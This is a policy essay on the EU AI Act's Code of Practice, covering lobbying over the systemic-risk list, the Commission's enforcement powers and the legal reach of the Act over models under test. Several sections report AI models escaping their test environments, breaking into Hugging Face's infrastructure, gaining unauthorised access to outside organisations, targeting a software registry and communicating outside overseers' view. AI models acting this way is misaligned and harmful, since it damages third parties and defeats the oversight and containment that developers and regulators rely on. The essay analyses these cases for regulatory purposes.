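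### How the list of mandatory risks changed

Loss of control was on the Code's list of systemic risks from the start. The first draft, of November 2024, listed six types: the four that remain in the final Code in some form, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. Automated research later became one of the possible causes of loss of control.

The Code's treatment of discrimination was more contested. The second draft still included large-scale illegal discrimination among the "systemic risks" that companies had to consider, as opposed to the additional risks that they could consider. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft then asked for it to become optional, in lobby papers with identical wording. The third draft, in March 2025, made the change. Companies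 would have to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" in a letter to the Commission. They argued that the drafts watered down the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

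The final text kept the same four mandatory risks but was somewhat firmer about the rest. Signatories must compile a wider list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and then decide which of these are systemic for their model. A company can therefore conclude that discrimination needs no further assessment under the chapter, but it must assess loss of control because that is one of the four mandatory risks.

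### The companies' access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their case on lobby papers and interviews with insiders. They found that the experts who chaired the working groups held special workshops for model providers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said that these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand, voted on other people's questions and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

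Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They say the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access during the last stage of drafting.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He told the investigators that the process could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. The chairs later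 wrote that the chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had involved "difficult trade-offs".

The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had a contract to promote Microsoft's Copilot in French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The groups complained about this to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The third contractor was CEPS, the think tank that had welcomed the Act's omission of extinction. But insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them less influence than the people who wrote the text.

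There is strong evidence of unequal access, but much less evidence that it weakened the rules on catastrophic risk. The clearest changes the investigators found concerned discrimination and copyright. One of their sources said that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" the fight over copyright.

### Does the Code give catastrophe too much weight?

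Many rights groups think the Code has its priorities backwards. Biased AI systems have already harmed people in European welfare systems, while loss of control on a catastrophic scale has not happened. Yet companies must always assess the risk of losing control and can set aside the risk of bias. Dinah van der Geest of the human-rights organisation Article 19 objected that the drafts let model providers decide which risks to rights were foreseeable.

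The legal reply is that Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. A small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover uses such as hiring. But those rules apply mainly to the companies that build the final product, and civil society groups protested against leaving the assessment to them. Bias in a model can spread to every product built on it, and the developer, who knows the training data, is often in the best position to find it. These are good reasons to put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but not to remove loss of control from it.

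Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and was invited to the provider workshops, object instead that some of the listed risks are too speculative to measure. If they are right, companies will spend money on tests that look scientific but mean little. OpenAI's "exploratory" tiers suggest the worry is reasonable.

But testers can measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine or hide a flaw from an expert reviewer, without knowing how likely a takeover is. The provider must then turn these results into a probability of harm, which is the weak step. For this step, the chapter allows rough estimates and appeals to the precautionary principle, under which poor data does not justify ignoring a serious danger.

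AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies the social effects of automated systems, sees talk of existential risk as an industry strategy. Critics took a similar view during the negotiations over the Act, calling such talk a distraction from present harms. The lobbying by Google and Microsoft fits this account well, since they tried to remove discrimination, a present harm, from the list.

Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that companies only want to talk about catastrophe. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign the final Code. The industry also resisted outside evaluation, which such companies would have less reason to fear if the tests were harmless. A company's motives are also weak evidence about whether a risk is real, because a company can exaggerate a danger for its own benefit and still be building something dangerous.

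### What the chairs thought was missing

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world and listed what the Commission still had to do. The Future of Life Institute reproduces their statement with the text.

They wanted regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models, since the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They also thought legal protection for whistleblowers was inadequate, and recommended a channel for employees to report dangers to the AI Office anonymously. Whistleblowing matters a good deal for loss of control, because a company's engineers may be the only people who know that a model has behaved alarmingly.

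The chairs' remaining requests were for the AI Office to have far more staff and money and to work more closely with other countries. They also worried that its employees were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development, and they proposed a special unit to do it.

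## Enforcement since August 2026 and the first loss-of-control cases

Providers of the most capable models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them and could not have fined a company that refused to cooperate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, calls the AI Office's approach during that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

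That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained four powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So far it has announced the use of only one:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Announced use up to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to many providers since 24 August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
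| 92 | Evaluate a model and get access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, and it can fine companies wherever they are headquartered.

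For catastrophic risk, the power to withdraw a model is more useful than the power to fine, because the Commission can use it before the harm happens. But it applies only to the EU market. It would not stop a company from running the model in its own data centres in America or remove copies of an open-source model that people had already downloaded.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The package also added a ninth banned practice, starting in December 2026, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

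The enforcement powers took effect on the date lawmakers set in 2024, and the Omnibus did not delay the systemic-risk rules or change the compute threshold.

The Act's rules on loss of control are therefore enforceable before many of its rules on everyday harms, contrary to the common claim that it ignores catastrophic risk. The Commission can already fine a company that fails to assess the risk of losing control of its model, while the main rules against biased hiring software will not apply for another year. The bans and disclosure duties already cover some everyday harms. National governments, which must enforce most of the high-risk rules, are also behind schedule. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

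### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In both cases, a developer failed to keep its own model within the limits it had set. People who worry about loss of control fear the same kind of failure on a larger scale. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, but the Commission now calls these events "loss-of-control incidents".

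OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one in future cases, because a model can escape without causing any of the harms on the Act's list of serious incidents.

In another OpenAI case, independent security researchers revealed in September that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

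If OpenAI's account is right, it probably had no duty to report. But an unsuccessful attack would also have caused none of the listed harms, and the AI Office needs to know about such attacks to judge whether a model is under control. OpenAI also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

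### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act may not have applied to these tests at all, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes.

On the narrow reading, a company has no duties under Article 55 for a model it hasn't released. This reading relies on three provisions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that a company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. *‘AI must remain under human direction’*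 (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

The wide reading starts from Article 55, which mentions risks from development. That mention would mean little if the law ignored everything that happened before release. The Code of Practice likewise calls for signatories to manage risk over the entire model lifecycle. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins when the main training run starts, and later versions by the same company count as the same model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that sources familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

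The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better when a company never releases the model, and a voluntary code and non-binding guidelines cannot extend the law. The wide reading is much stronger for a model that reaches the market, because the provider then has to show that it assessed the risks properly, including those from development.

It is unclear which of these descriptions fits the OpenAI case. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), one of the two models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) would not exempt the test, because that article covers only testing before a model is placed on the market. Huxiu, however, treats the models as unreleased and says OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards. The answer may depend on whether a test version with weaker safeguards is legally the same model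 as the one customers use, and the guidelines suggest that it is. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by escaping.

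The timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI already had duties in July but the Commission's power to fine began in August. A fine for the breach itself could therefore be challenged as retroactive. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that OpenAI had still not corrected the problem after 2 August, or had given misleading answers since then.

### Models that never leave the company

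The exemption matters most for models that a company uses only internally, for example to write its software or help develop the next model. Recital 97 says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports Andrš's argument that the Act can cover models a company never releases, although a recital cannot override the definitions in Article 3.

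If the narrow reading prevails, a company could run the most capable model in the world internally without any EU obligation to assess its risks, secure it or report incidents. That would be a serious gap for anyone worried about existential risk, because a model could escape human control without ever being released, and a developer will usually encounter a dangerous new ability before the public does. In the OpenAI case, for example, Huxiu reports that, according to outside safety experts, the company's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May and allowed training to continue.

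A research exemption is reasonable because it spares universities and small developers paperwork before they have anything to sell. Companies also need somewhere to provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and they might test less if every alarming result counted against them. But these reasons don't justify leaving the test environment unregulated, because a model that escapes from it can harm people who never agreed to take part in the research.

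Lawmakers could have made the rules apply at a different stage. Huxiu cites an Illinois law that covers development as well as release, and says US state laws partly control what happens inside companies through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. Even under these state laws, the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

### What the AI Office has done so far

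The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to Huxiu. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, later said that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

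OpenAI and Anthropic also received separate requests. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The demand became public on 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported it.

On the same day, Virkkunen attended a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Herbosch, and one of its main tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

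The panel then helped write questions for the two companies. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Whether the EU was affected matters legally because Article 55 deals with risks "at Union level". Uuk notes that in November the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

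The Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine by 6 December. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But on 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc.

The law itself partly explains the slow start. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the provider's answers to an information request are insufficient. The Commission also has reason to prepare carefully, since a defeat in court could establish the narrow reading for every later case. But Article 92 allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office therefore did not have to wait for the companies' replies before testing a model that had already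 broken into another company.

### Whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan, or about one for each provider that received a request in August. They must also keep up with a technology that changes every few months. The chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter had asked for far more staff. The scientific panel and a new lead scientific adviser add expertise, but most of the panel's members have full-time jobs elsewhere, mainly at universities.

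The AI Office has so few staff that it depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, so the complaint is somewhat unfair to the company, but it is a fairer criticism of the system because outsiders made the facts public in the RubyGems case.

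The November 2026 open letter to the European Council made the same criticism more broadly. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify evaluation results as well as compute figures. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

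The letter says that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents this year. The Commission had not publicly confirmed this and was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the EU had been affected. The case for verification doesn't depend on whether these attacks happened, because a regulator that cannot repeat a company's tests has little basis for rejecting the company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable.

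The AI Office has opened some reporting channels that do not depend on the providers: a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which partly meets a request from the Code's chairs. These channels help only if somebody outside the company notices a problem or somebody inside is willing to report it.

The Commission denies that the Act is toothless. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Act was "fully enforced". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen reports, citing the AFP news agency. The Act was fully enforceable by then, but "fully enforced" was an overstatement because the Commission had sent only its first requests.

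Virkkunen has also said that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again, and that the EU is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter's signatories want the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.
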